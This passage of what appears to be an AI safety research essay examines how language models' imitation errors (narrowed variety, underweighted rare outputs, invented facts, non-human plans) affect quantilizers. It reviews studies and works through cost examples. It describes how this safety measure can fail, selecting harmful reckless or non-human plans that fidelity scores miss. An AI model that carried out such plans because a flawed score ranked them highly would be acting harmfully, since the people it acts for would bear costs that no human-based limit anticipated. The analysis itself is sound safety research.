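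Merging might limit a quantilizer's choices, because the quantilizer could not choose the darker room without the advice on caffeine. Merging is a bigger problem for plans, since two plans that each make sense may conflict when combined. Quality control could help if it removes nonsense that no person would write, but it could also remove ordinary human mistakes and unpopular ideas.

Neither explanation applies to the tests by Jang and colleagues in which the whole response was a single letter or number. A model that answers "A" 200 times hasn't merged different answers into one, and "B" wasn't a low-quality answer when the instructions asked for it 30% of the time. The two studies are compatible if post-training mostly merges long answers and removes low-quality ones, but also makes models give the same answer repeatedly when they have to choose between options.

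Lake and colleagues also found that a pretrained model can imitate a post-trained one without any change to its weights. When the prompt included examples and hints about the content, the pretrained model's responses were as similar to those of post-trained models as those models' responses were to each other. A prompt that makes the answers this similar to an assistant's may also narrow them as much as post-training does, so an operator who uses one to get helpful answers may lose the pretrained model's variety.

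*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence that post-training can be harmless. It compared models with official statistics and large surveys about Americans' health, work, education, spending and crime. When a model is asked whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, for example, its probability of "yes" should match the share of 16-year-olds who have. The study averaged over different orders of the answers to cancel out position bias. Instruction tuning did not substantially change the scores, which rose for some models and fell for others.

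This may be partly because the models had little accuracy to lose. Plečko and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than a naive guess and 100 is statistically indistinguishable from the real figures. On simple questions like this one, the best average was 22 when they read the probabilities of the answers and 41 when they asked for a probability directly. Their scale also stops at zero, so a model that goes from slightly worse than the naive guess to much worse shows no change, whereas its SimBench score would fall sharply. On the more detailed questions, giving the national average for every group would have scored 46, more than any of the models, including GPT-4.1.

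### Variety within one person and between people

A model can give varied answers without simulating different people. Suppose we ask 100 simulated people what colour they associate with "obligation", and each picks a colour at random every time. The pooled answers would vary, but there would be no consistent differences between the simulated people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, separated variation within each simulated person from variation between them by asking each one twice.

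Murthy and colleagues used 199 words for which earlier researchers had collected two colour choices from each human participant. A person's two choices for a word were usually closer to each other than to other people's choices, so individuals have their own associations. The researchers measured the difference between the variation within individuals and the variation across the population. It averaged 15.82 among people, and all the models scored far lower. Models trained on preferences scored 0.495 lower on average than versions without that training. This effect was statistically clear but small next to the human figure, so preference training probably explains only a small part of the gap between models and people.

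In the second task, participants judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered it in models by about 0.08 on average, though it did not consistently reduce variety in the two Gemma models. Only a few models without preference training reached the human level. Unlike people, the models generally did not show more variety about politicians than about animals.

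The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and have only 7 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for current systems. Most of the pairs compare an instruction-tuned model with one trained further on preferences, usually from another AI. The only purely pretrained model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out. The study therefore shows what preference training adds after instruction tuning, but does not measure the effect of instruction tuning itself.

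Murthy and colleagues also tried to create different individuals by changing the prompt. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased variety more than describing a person's race, gender, home town, age and job. An operator who measured only variety would choose the scrambled text, although it gives the model no information about how anyone would answer.

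## Rare outputs and outputs no human would produce

A model can leave out rare things that people do and also add things that nobody does. Suppose a model imitates many clerks who each receive an invoice whose bank details have just changed.

| Response | Clerks | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | 90% | 90% |
| Ring the supplier first | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Notice that the new account belongs to a colleague | 0.1% | 0.01% |
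| Pay into an account number that appears nowhere in the records | 0% | 0.09% |

The model gives the rarest human response a tenth of the probability it has among the clerks, and moves the other nine-tenths to something no clerk would do. Its total variation distance (TV) from the clerks is 0.0009 and its KL divergence is 0.0023 nats, so by the usual scores it would be more faithful than any language model described so far.

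### Where the missing probability goes

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so researchers can't directly check a model's estimate for a rare one. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, replaced English with an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million English sentences from the web and treated whatever it produced as the language. Then they trained new models on a million sentences from this source and measured the error on 500,000 others:

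$$\text{error}(x) = \ln p_{\text{model}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{true}}(x).$$

The new models underestimated the probability of most of these sentences, with larger errors for rarer ones. Some underestimation is unavoidable on this measure, because the average error over sentences from the source is −KL(true‖model), which is negative for any imperfect model. A negative average also doesn't prove that the model gives rare sentences as a group too little probability. If a model halves the probability of one sentence and raises that of an equally rare one by half, their total probability stays the same, but the average error is −0.14.

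A further test gives better evidence. LeBrun and colleagues found no sign that the models gave common sentences too much probability, so the missing probability had to be elsewhere. The researchers made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model's probability estimates were about right after a few edits but too high after more. It also overestimated the probability of strings of random tokens.

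With more training data (30 million sentences), the errors shrank and then levelled off. When a model saw the same million sentences repeatedly, its error on them almost disappeared after about five passes, but it continued to underestimate the probability of new ones. These were small models, and the artificial language probably has less structure than English. But most of the models had the same design as the source, which should have made it easier to copy.

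### Cutting off the tail

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offer a simple picture of how a model comes to make both errors. They treat its distribution for the next word as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{model}} = \lambda P_{\text{human}} + (1-\lambda)\,Q,$$

where Q spreads its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary and λ is close to 1. The Q part is a hedge against the heavy prediction loss for omitting something that people write.

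If λ is 0.99, a 30-word sentence keeps 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% of its human probability, and the other 26% goes to versions with at least one stray word. Longer sentences, which tend to be rarer, lose more. This fits much of what LeBrun and colleagues found, though the errors they measured grew faster with length than a constant loss per word would produce.

A stray word can also make the text after it worse. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a 5-gram model, an old design that predicts each word by counting which words followed the previous four in its training data. When they mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution over all words, the model produced normal medical prose until it drew a word that had never followed the previous four. It then had no counts for the new sequence, so it continued with random words.

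The usual remedy is truncation, which sets the probability of unlikely words to zero at each step. Top-p sampling, used in *Artificial Hivemind*, is one example. When a document began with "Donald", a large version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next word, so top-p sampling at 0.95 would exclude every other next word.

Hewitt and colleagues instead propose a fixed probability cutoff, which they lower when many continuations are plausible. But no cutoff can perfectly separate noise from rare human choices. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 1% of the probability in Q, the average noise word has a probability of about two in ten million. A typical cutoff in their work is three in 10,000. It has to be much higher than the average because the noise is uneven and nobody knows its exact level. A cutoff that high also removes any real continuation that one person in 10,000 would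 choose, so a quantilizer can't select a plan that begins that way at any value of q.

### Rare words in recent models

Newer work suggests that the sampling rule still strongly affects the tail. *GRAFT* (2026) counted rare words in text from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. These models used common words about as often as people did but rare words less often, and the shortage in the rarest group was no smaller with 652 million parameters than with 105 million. For comparison, changing only the sampling rule took a single GPT-2 model from using almost no rare words to using 1.27 times as many as people.

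A common check would have missed the shortage of rare words. It uses GPT-2 to score how predictable the generated text is, and text without rare words is more predictable. An operator who chose an imitator by this score could therefore choose the one that omits the most of them.

Part of the problem may come from how models learn. Training raises the model's score for a rare token when the token appears in the text, and lowers it slightly at every step when it doesn't. These changes should balance when the token's probability equals its true frequency. But Adam, the standard training method, divides each change by a running average of the size of recent changes. That average is highest just after the token appears, which shrinks the increase, and it falls during the long gap that follows, which enlarges the decreases.

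Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, calculated the effect for a simplified relative of Adam and a token that appears at regular intervals. Let κ be the gap between appearances divided by the length of the running average's memory. The token's probability then settles at

$$\frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

times its true frequency, which is 77% for κ = 1 and about 3% for κ = 10. In simulations where tokens appeared at random, the loss was greater still for large κ.

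With a batch of 4,096 tokens and a common memory setting, κ exceeds 1 for tokens rarer than about one in 80,000. But large models train on batches of millions of tokens. With four million per batch, the threshold would be about one in 80 million, so far fewer tokens would be affected. Kar tested only toy models and a very small language model. Rare behaviour also differs from rare vocabulary, because a plan that hardly anyone would think of may consist entirely of common words.

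### How a small leak grows

Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the text somewhere no person would go. If the chances are independent, the probability that this happens within 500 tokens is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

At 0.01% per token it is about 5%, and keeping it below 1% would require a rate of about 0.002%.

Independence is only a rough assumption. The risk probably depends on the subject, for instance. If half of all texts had a risk of 0.2% per token and the other half had none, the figure would be 32% instead of 39%. The effects of a departure also vary. A misspelling may do no harm, while an invented fact can shape the rest of a plan. A text may also contradict itself even if no single token looks wrong.

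*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measures how errors build up in pretrained models with up to 72 billion parameters. The test uses a model's probabilities to compare how surprising its own text is with how surprising human text is. For a perfect imitator, the two averages would be equal. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Human text stayed about equally surprising throughout, or became slightly less so, but the models' text became more surprising as it went on.

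Size made little difference for ordinary prose. In the newer model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, a model ten times as large had about 26% less of this error on articles and stories, and 55% less on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that models derail after producing something they saw only once in training, which they then have to continue with little experience. If the frequency of the item ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such an item after m training examples shrinks as

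$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

For code, with a measured α of about 1.5, ten times as much data should cut the chance by more than half. For stories, with an α of about 1.1, it should cut the chance by only a fifth, because more text keeps adding new rare cases. The measured improvements are close to these predictions, but three datasets are too few to establish the explanation, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

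Chatbots still write long, coherent answers because their developers trade coverage for stability. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both made the models' own text less surprising but made the models worse at predicting human text. The largest instruction-tuned models overshot, producing text less surprising than human text. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could avoid this trade-off, removing the excess surprise without worsening prediction, if it could accurately forecast how uncertain the rest of a text will be after each possible token. They concede that the procedure is impractical.

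### Falsehoods that prediction makes likely

Some outputs are fluent but false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would produce plausible falsehoods even if everything in the training text were true. For example, a good predictor must assign high probability to a date after "was born on", because people write a date there. If the person's birthday never appeared in training, nothing in their name reveals it, so the model can only spread that probability over the 365 possible dates, 364 of which are wrong.

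Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using an idea from Alan Turing. If 20% of the observations in a large sample are of things that appeared exactly once, then about 20% of further observations will be of something new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Their general proof starts from an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Mix equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and count a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. When there are far more possible falsehoods than truths,

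$$\text{rate of false outputs} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times (\text{rate of misclassified statements}) - \delta.$$

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their true total probability. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. For facts with no pattern, classification is close to guessing and wrong about half the time, so nearly all of the outputs must be false.

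A model can avoid these errors by giving up on prediction. A program that looked up a few stored answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would imitate people very badly. The bound therefore doesn't cover post-trained models, which need not keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues think that falsehoods survive post-training largely because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so guessing raises a model's score. Even for pretrained models, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, find no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly in the training text, or about systematic facts such as sums.

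Many false statements are ones that people would make. People repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and a faithful imitator should repeat them at the same rate. Students also bluff in exams. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most people would say that they had no idea. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. Hardly any literate adult would make this mistake. This kind of error can disappear as models improve, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counts letters reliably.

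The invented account number in the clerks' example is harder to get rid of. A real clerk who doesn't have a supplier's number looks it up. Account numbers follow no pattern that a model could learn, and most appear in public text once or never, so where a document needs a number, a pretrained model will tend to invent a plausible one.

Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical results showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. An imitator trained only on examples of human behaviour may therefore be unable to avoid both errors, however good the examples are.

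### Outputs that fit no real person

Kalai and colleagues note that the best models rarely write nonsense. These models' non-human outputs are more likely to combine pieces that are each ordinary. For example, one sentence from LeBrun and colleagues' artificial language mentions a couple travelling with "their son, aged between 12 and 19". One son has only one age, but a check on individual words would miss the mistake, because every word fits the ones next to it and reporters do describe groups of teenagers this way.

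The same problem occurs when a simulated person says things that don't fit who they are. When GPT-4 simulated a five-year-old, it divided the distance to the moon by a car's speed and gave a correct answer that no child of that age would give. A model that draws each survey answer separately can make the same person deeply religious in one answer and a convinced atheist in the next.

A post-trained model may also drop its role and reply that, as an AI, it has no opinions. These replies are easy to filter out because they usually mention that the model is an AI. A study's total of invalid replies doesn't show how common they are, because it also includes badly formatted replies.

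Repetition is another familiar failure. Text with too little entropy tends to repeat itself, and text with too much becomes incoherent. Cao and colleagues confirmed this pattern in their own samples. People repeat themselves too, but they don't normally fill a page with the same sentence. An operator who lowers the temperature to get rid of gibberish may therefore get repetitive text instead.

### What a clean sample can rule out

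Suppose a team reads 1,000 plans drawn from an imitator and finds none that a person wouldn't write. If such plans occurred at rate r, the chance of finding none would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still 5% when r is 0.3%. So at 95% confidence, the team can rule out only rates above about 0.3%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that rate to 30% if the score ranked the non-human plans highest. In general, if a team finds no such plans among N, the upper bound on their rate is about 3/N for the imitator and 3/(Nq) for the quantilizer.

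| Clean samples | Highest rate not ruled out | With q = 0.1 | With q = 0.01 | With q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

To show that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks a non-human plan at most 1% of the time, the team would need about 30,000 samples that contain no non-human plans, and readers who would recognize every such plan. If the readers recognize only half of them, every limit in the table doubles, up to 100%. The samples must also come from the prompts that the agent will actually face, because a clean record on routine invoices is weak evidence about an unusual one.

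A plan's absence from records of human writing gives the readers hardly any evidence that it is non-human, because people constantly write things that no one has written before. LeBrun and colleagues counted phrases of three or more tokens in web text and found that, even after ten million phrases, the next one still had a substantial chance of being new.

Other methods look for rare behaviour without waiting for it to turn up by chance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a model gives severely bad responses to prompts from a specified distribution. It covers ten open-weight models as well as commercial ones that outsiders can only query. Its estimates agreed closely with those from plain random sampling where both were used. The paper makes no claim about accuracy at the much lower probabilities that matter when q is small. The method also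 needs a measure of how bad a response is, so it can't find kinds of failure that the measure doesn't detect.

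## Attempts to make models match human distributions

Companies don't train their assistants to answer in the same proportions as people, so a fairly simple correction might remove much of the mismatch. Researchers have tried changing how they sample from a model, training it on survey results, and adjusting its weights. A correction can help a quantilizer only if it brings the model closer to people and the model produces the actions themselves.

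### Raising the temperature

The cheapest correction is to sample at a higher temperature. At temperature T, a token with probability p gets the new probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

When T is above 1, the ratios between token probabilities shrink, so rare tokens become more likely relative to common ones. The tokens' ranking by probability never changes, and a token with a probability of zero stays at zero. The formula also applies equally to rare human answers and to nonsense, and there are far more possible nonsense answers.

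Suppose 70% of people answer A and 30% answer B. A model assigns 99.89% probability to A and 0.1% to B, and spreads the remaining 0.01% evenly over 10,000 tokens that make no sense as answers.

| Temperature | A | B | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.89% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 94.7% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 1.6% | 49.2% |

Restoring the 70/30 ratio between A and B would require a temperature of about 8, at which more than 99% of the answers would be nonsense. Truncating the least likely tokens first would help here, but only because B is much more likely than any single nonsense token.

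Higher temperatures have done little to bring models' survey answers closer to the human distribution. When Jang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5 on 13 poll questions, the total variation distance (TV) between its answers and the real ones fell only from 0.479 to 0.463.

The drawback is clearer in longer texts. In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, a post on a personal site, Rosmine (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 185,000 web documents and counted two faults in their writing: stray non-English characters, and three sentences in a row that start with the same word.

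| Source of texts | Texts with non-English characters | Texts with repeated openings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| Model, temperature 0.7 | 1% | 53.3% |
| Model, temperature 0.8 | 3.2% | 43.8% |
| Model, temperature 0.9 | 9.1% | 29.9% |
| Model, temperature 1 | 36.5% | 16.3% |

At temperature 1, the model repeated openings about as often as people do, but more than a third of its texts contained stray characters. No temperature in the table produced text close to people's on both measures.

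### Training on survey results

A more direct approach is to train a model on the proportions themselves. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset built for this purpose. Its training set has 3,229 Pew questions, with the answers of 22 groups of Americans. Each prompt contains a group's name and a question, and training adjusts the model's token probabilities for the answer options to match the group's percentages. The loss is KL(h‖m), as in pretraining.

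Suh and colleagues then tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions, some on topics absent from the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They measured the Wasserstein distance, as Santurkar and colleagues had. They estimated the noise floor, the error from sampling alone, by resampling the real respondents and comparing the result with the original sample.

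| Source of the predicted distribution | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training closed 41% of the gap in error between the best prompt and the noise floor on OpinionQA, and 50% on the General Social Survey. The remaining error is about three times the noise floor.

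The improvement extended to groups that the training data left out. SubPOP's training set has no age groups, but Llama 2 7B's error for people aged 65 and over fell from 0.195 to 0.115. The floor for this large group is only 0.013, so a good deal of error remains. The trained model also learned to use a group's description. Its training data included only two levels of education, but when it was prompted to represent each of six levels, its predictions differed between levels in roughly the way real people's answers do. The untrained model's predictions did not follow this pattern.

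More data would probably help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that a dataset 25 times as large would bring Mistral 7B's error down to 0.07, which is more than twice the floor.

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports similar training on the World Values Survey. Training improved the models overall, but they did worse on new questions than on new countries. The opposite result would have been better for an agent, because a decision that nobody has faced before is more like a new question than a new country.

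Training on SubPOP changes the model's own answer probabilities instead of having it write a list of percentages, so a quantilizer could sample from the model directly. But each sample is only the letter of an answer option. Centaur, which was trained on choices in psychology experiments, has much the same limitation. These results don't show whether a model that matches human proportions more closely when picking letters would also do so when writing plans.

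### What a model states and what it answers

The percentages a model states usually match opinion polls better than its token probabilities do. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three models to predict the opinions of particular countries and found that the two measures disagreed about the most common answer on 37% of World Values Survey questions.

They treat the stated percentages as what the model knows and the token probabilities as how it behaves, and combine the two:

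$$D = w\,D_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}.$$

They choose the weight w so that the combination stays close to the stated percentages but usually still ranks the answer with the highest token probability first. For example, suppose the token probabilities are 5% for A and 95% for B, and the stated percentages are 60% for A and 40% for B. Giving the token probabilities a weight of 0.2 produces 49% for A and 51% for B, which puts B just ahead.

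Liu and colleagues tested this on six models and three sets of opinion data. The combination agreed with the model's top answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages. However, it was further from the human answers, with a TV of 0.338 compared with 0.288 for the stated percentages. It was still much closer than the token probabilities alone, for which the published scores of Qwen2.5-72B imply a TV between 0.50 and 0.65.

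It makes sense for Liu and colleagues to keep the model's most likely answer, because they want the distribution to also describe what the model will do in use. A quantilizer's operator wants to know what people do, so keeping that answer has no value for a quantilizer.

Stated percentages may match a population's answers well only because both are spread fairly evenly. On a scale where 1 means an even spread, the stated percentages had an average entropy of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for people. OLMo 3.1 32B's stated percentages fitted Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues point out that Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly.

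### When nobody can list the options

Drawing from stated percentages with a random number generator requires a list of answers or, for a quantity, a scale. In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a grid of quantiles from a text. Quantiles are the values below which 10%, 20% and so on of the outcomes fall. The method also looks up similar cases and their known outcomes. On data from Airbnb and a second source, its prediction intervals were half as wide as those of earlier methods. To draw a number from such a prediction, one picks a random percentage and reads off the value. But a grid that stops at the 99th percentile gives almost no information about the top 0.1%, which is all that a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might keep.

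Plans have no fixed list of options and no numerical scale. One could ask a model to write 20 plans and say how common each is, as in verbalized sampling, but any plan missing from the list would get a probability of zero. If 200 different plans would each occur to one person in 1,000, together they make up a fifth of what people would do, and a list of 20 omits at least 180 of them. Jang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method of varying the prompt, which cannot add options that the model already excludes.

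A partial solution is to list kinds of action instead of whole plans. For a clerk with a suspicious invoice, the kinds might be paying it, ringing the supplier and refusing. The operator draws one of these from good estimates of human behaviour, and the model then writes the details. If k is the kind of action, the probability of a complete plan a is

$$P(a) = P(k)\,P(a \mid k).$$

The estimates correct the first factor but not the second. This may be enough for the clerk, whose choice matters more than the wording of the email. It would do little for a research plan, where nearly everything that could go wrong is in the details. A correction for tasks like that has to change what the model writes.

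### Training a model to draw at random

One possibility is to teach models the general skill of sampling outcomes in the right proportions. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 post-trained models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each training prompt was a request for one random number from a stated distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread.

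Baldelli and colleagues compared two training methods. The first used the correct probability of every next token. For example, if the answer should be 12 in 20% of cases, 17 in 30% and 25 in 50%, the first digit should be 1 half the time, and after a 1 the next digit should be 2 in 40% of cases and 7 in 60%. Calculating these probabilities requires a list of all the possible answers. The second method used only numbers drawn from the distribution. Both worked about equally well, which is encouraging because we could only collect samples of human plans.

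The skill carried over to kinds of distribution that the models had not trained on, where the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. One of these distributions had four separate peaks, although no training curve had more than one peak inside its range. Choosing the best temperature for each request in hindsight worked better than the training only for the smallest model.

The effect of training also carried over, less reliably, to ordinary language. Chandar Research Lab's web summary of the paper gives two examples. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B put 80% of its probability on Wednesday before training, and its top answer had about 40% afterwards. Gemma 3 27B named one of its four most common cities in 74% of its answers before training and in 15% or 24% afterwards, depending on the training method. Over 102 such requests, eight of the 12 models gave clearly more distinct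 answers after training, while three gave fewer.

Training sometimes lowered the quality of the answers. On NoveltyBench, GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct responses after training, but its score for useful variety fell from 3.8 to 2.2 or 2.6. Many of the models also got worse at arithmetic word problems.

None of these language tests compares the models' answers with people's. Someone asked for a random city might well say Paris or London, so training a model to name hundreds of cities evenly could make it less like people. The closest available comparison is how well the models predict existing text. Qwen3-14B's predictions improved by about 0.02 nats per token. This shows that training did not simply flatten the model's probabilities, but the improvement is far too small to show that its writing now matches the human distribution.

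The training was also least accurate in the tails. For distributions with no upper limit, Baldelli and colleagues cut off the extreme values and added their probability to the last value they kept. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B once answered with a number around 10³¹ when asked to draw from a distribution with a mean of 1. Such answers came mostly from untrained models, but the smallest trained model gave some too. The headline results use a median across distributions, which hides most such answers. A quantilizer that scored larger numbers higher would pick these answers.

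### Going part of the way back

An operator can also undo some of the post-training. If θ₀ stands for a model's pretrained weights and θ₁ for its post-trained weights, the simplest mixture is

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1,$$

with λ between 0 and 1. This takes no further training, but it requires access to both sets of weights. The result is an ordinary language model that can write whole plans.

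Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that a mixture of a pretrained model and its post-trained version can do better than either one. The best mixture scored 20.4 on SimBench, compared with 7.7 for the pretrained model and 18.2 for the post-trained one, but this is still far from the 100 that a perfect prediction would score. Picking the best of several mixtures after seeing their scores makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new questions.

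Their other results concern a different kind of calibration. A model is calibrated about facts if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. With λ = 0.9, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on reasoning problems than the fully post-trained version, and its average calibration error fell from 0.198 to 0.074. An imitator needs to give wrong answers as often as people do, which good calibration about the right answer doesn't ensure.

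Jang and colleagues' mixtures better show what happens to draws. Halfway between Qwen2.5's pretrained and post-trained weights, the average TV from the stated distributions was 0.291, only about a third of the way from the pretrained model's error to the post-trained model's. Moving back towards the pretrained weights also undoes some of post-training's safety improvements. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier found that toxicity rose as λ fell, although no mixture was less safe than the pretrained model.

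*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) changes the post-training instead, to preserve the full range of answers. On unfamiliar multiple-choice tasks, the tuned model predicted the answers better than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free text, it matched the pretrained model in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in four and worse in one. The free-text result is the relevant one for a quantilizer over plans. It suggests that post-training can avoid most of the damage but adds little accuracy beyond pretraining.

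### Better on average, worse in the tail

Rosmine's post proposes distribution fine-tuning, which trains a model on how a whole collection of its outputs compares with a collection of human texts. The results are self-reported, the algorithm is proprietary, and Rosmine offers to train other people's models with it, so this is weaker evidence than a published method would provide.

The main measure compares embeddings of human and model texts and is zero only if the two distributions match. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.018, down from 0.037 with the best ordinary fine-tuning. Another language model, given a human text and a generated one, chose the generated text 40% of the time, up from about 25%. MAUVE, the older measure that sorts texts into clusters, gave both versions 0.997 out of 1, so it could not detect the difference.

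The new model's texts had become more human as a whole, but 8.1% of them contained non-English characters, compared with 0.1% of human texts and 1% of texts from ordinary fine-tuning at a temperature of 0.7. If a faulty score favoured those texts, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would choose only those texts. A simple filter can remove non-English characters, but not invented facts or steps that no person would take.

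The same thing can happen with any correction that researchers judge by an average. Suppose people split 60/40 between two actions. Before training, a model gives these actions probabilities of 80% and 19.9%, and gives 0.1% to an action that no person would take. After training, the figures are 59.7%, 39.8% and 0.5%. TV has fallen from 0.20 to 0.005, but if the score ranks the non-human action highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would now choose it 50% of the time, up from 10%.

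## How each imitation error changes what a quantilizer does

When a model supplies the base distribution, a quantilizer's average cost is at most 1/q times the model's average cost, which can differ greatly from the cost of what people do. If m(a) is the model's probability for an action, h(a) the human probability and c(a) the cost, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}[c] \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{h}[c] + \sum_a \big(m(a)-h(a)\big)\,c(a)\Big).$$

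Operators can estimate the human cost from experience because they know roughly how much damage people do. They can't estimate the sum on the right, which is the extra cost of imitation errors, in the same way. This sum is negative if the model avoids harmful things that people do, and it can be very large if the model gives even a little probability to something disastrous. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes the related point that KL penalties can keep an agent close to an imitator without keeping it close to the person being imitated.

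### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent chooses among ordinary, skilled, reckless and non-human plans. One person in 100 would try a reckless plan, and nobody would try a non-human one. Only these two kinds do harm, but they get the highest scores because the score doesn't count harm.

| Plan | Score | Cost | People | Narrowed model | Narrowed model with a leak | Broad model |
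|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 89% | 98.8% | 98.79% | 88% |
| Skilled | 2 | 0 | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Reckless | 3 | 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Non-human | 4 | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer samples from the top 10% of human plans by score. That tenth contains all the reckless plans, which make up 1% of the human distribution, and the other nine percentage points are skilled plans. The quantilizer therefore picks a reckless plan 10% of the time, with an average score of 2.1 and an average cost of 10. Simply imitating people would give an average score of 1.12 and an average cost of 1.

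| Base distribution | TV from people | Score, q = 0.1 | Cost, q = 0.1 | Score, q = 0.01 | Cost, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 2.1 | 10 | 3 | 100 |
| Narrowed model | 0.098 | 1.13 | 1 | 2.1 | 10 |
| Narrowed model with a leak | 0.098 | 1.13 | 11 | 2.12 | 110 |
| Broad model | 0.01 | 2.3 | 1,010 | 4 | 10,000 |

The narrowed model shows variance compression. At q = 0.1 it makes the quantilizer safer, with a cost of 1 instead of 10, but nearly useless, because 88% of the chosen plans are ordinary. Cutting q to 0.01 brings the score back to 2.1 but also returns the cost to 10, because the top 1% of the narrowed model has the same make-up as the top 10% of people, with nine skilled plans for every reckless one. If a model shrinks the whole upper tail evenly, the operator needs a smaller q and more samples but gets the same trade-off between score and cost.

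A leak that moves 0.01% of the probability from ordinary plans to non-human ones raises the cost to 11 at q = 0.1 and to 110 at q = 0.01, above the limits of 10 and 100 that an operator would calculate from the human cost. Taylor's theorem still holds for the model's own average cost, which is 1.1, but the operator doesn't know that number. Someone who read 10,000 of the model's plans would have a 37% chance of seeing no non-human ones.

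The broad model copies people almost perfectly, except that it assigns 1% of its probability to non-human plans. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer over this model has a cost of 1,010, about a hundred times that of a quantilizer over real people.

### Why fidelity scores can rank models in the wrong order

The broad model is by far the most dangerous, but total variation distance (TV) makes it look about ten times as faithful as the narrowed ones. KL(h‖m), the divergence that pretraining minimizes, gives the same ranking, with 0.01 nats for the broad model and 0.15 for the narrowed ones. KL(m‖h) is infinite for both models that have a leak. An infinite value shows that there is a leak, but it doesn't distinguish a quantilizer with a cost of 11 from one with a cost of 1,010. None of these measures accounts for how harmful an action is or how the quantilizer's score ranks it.

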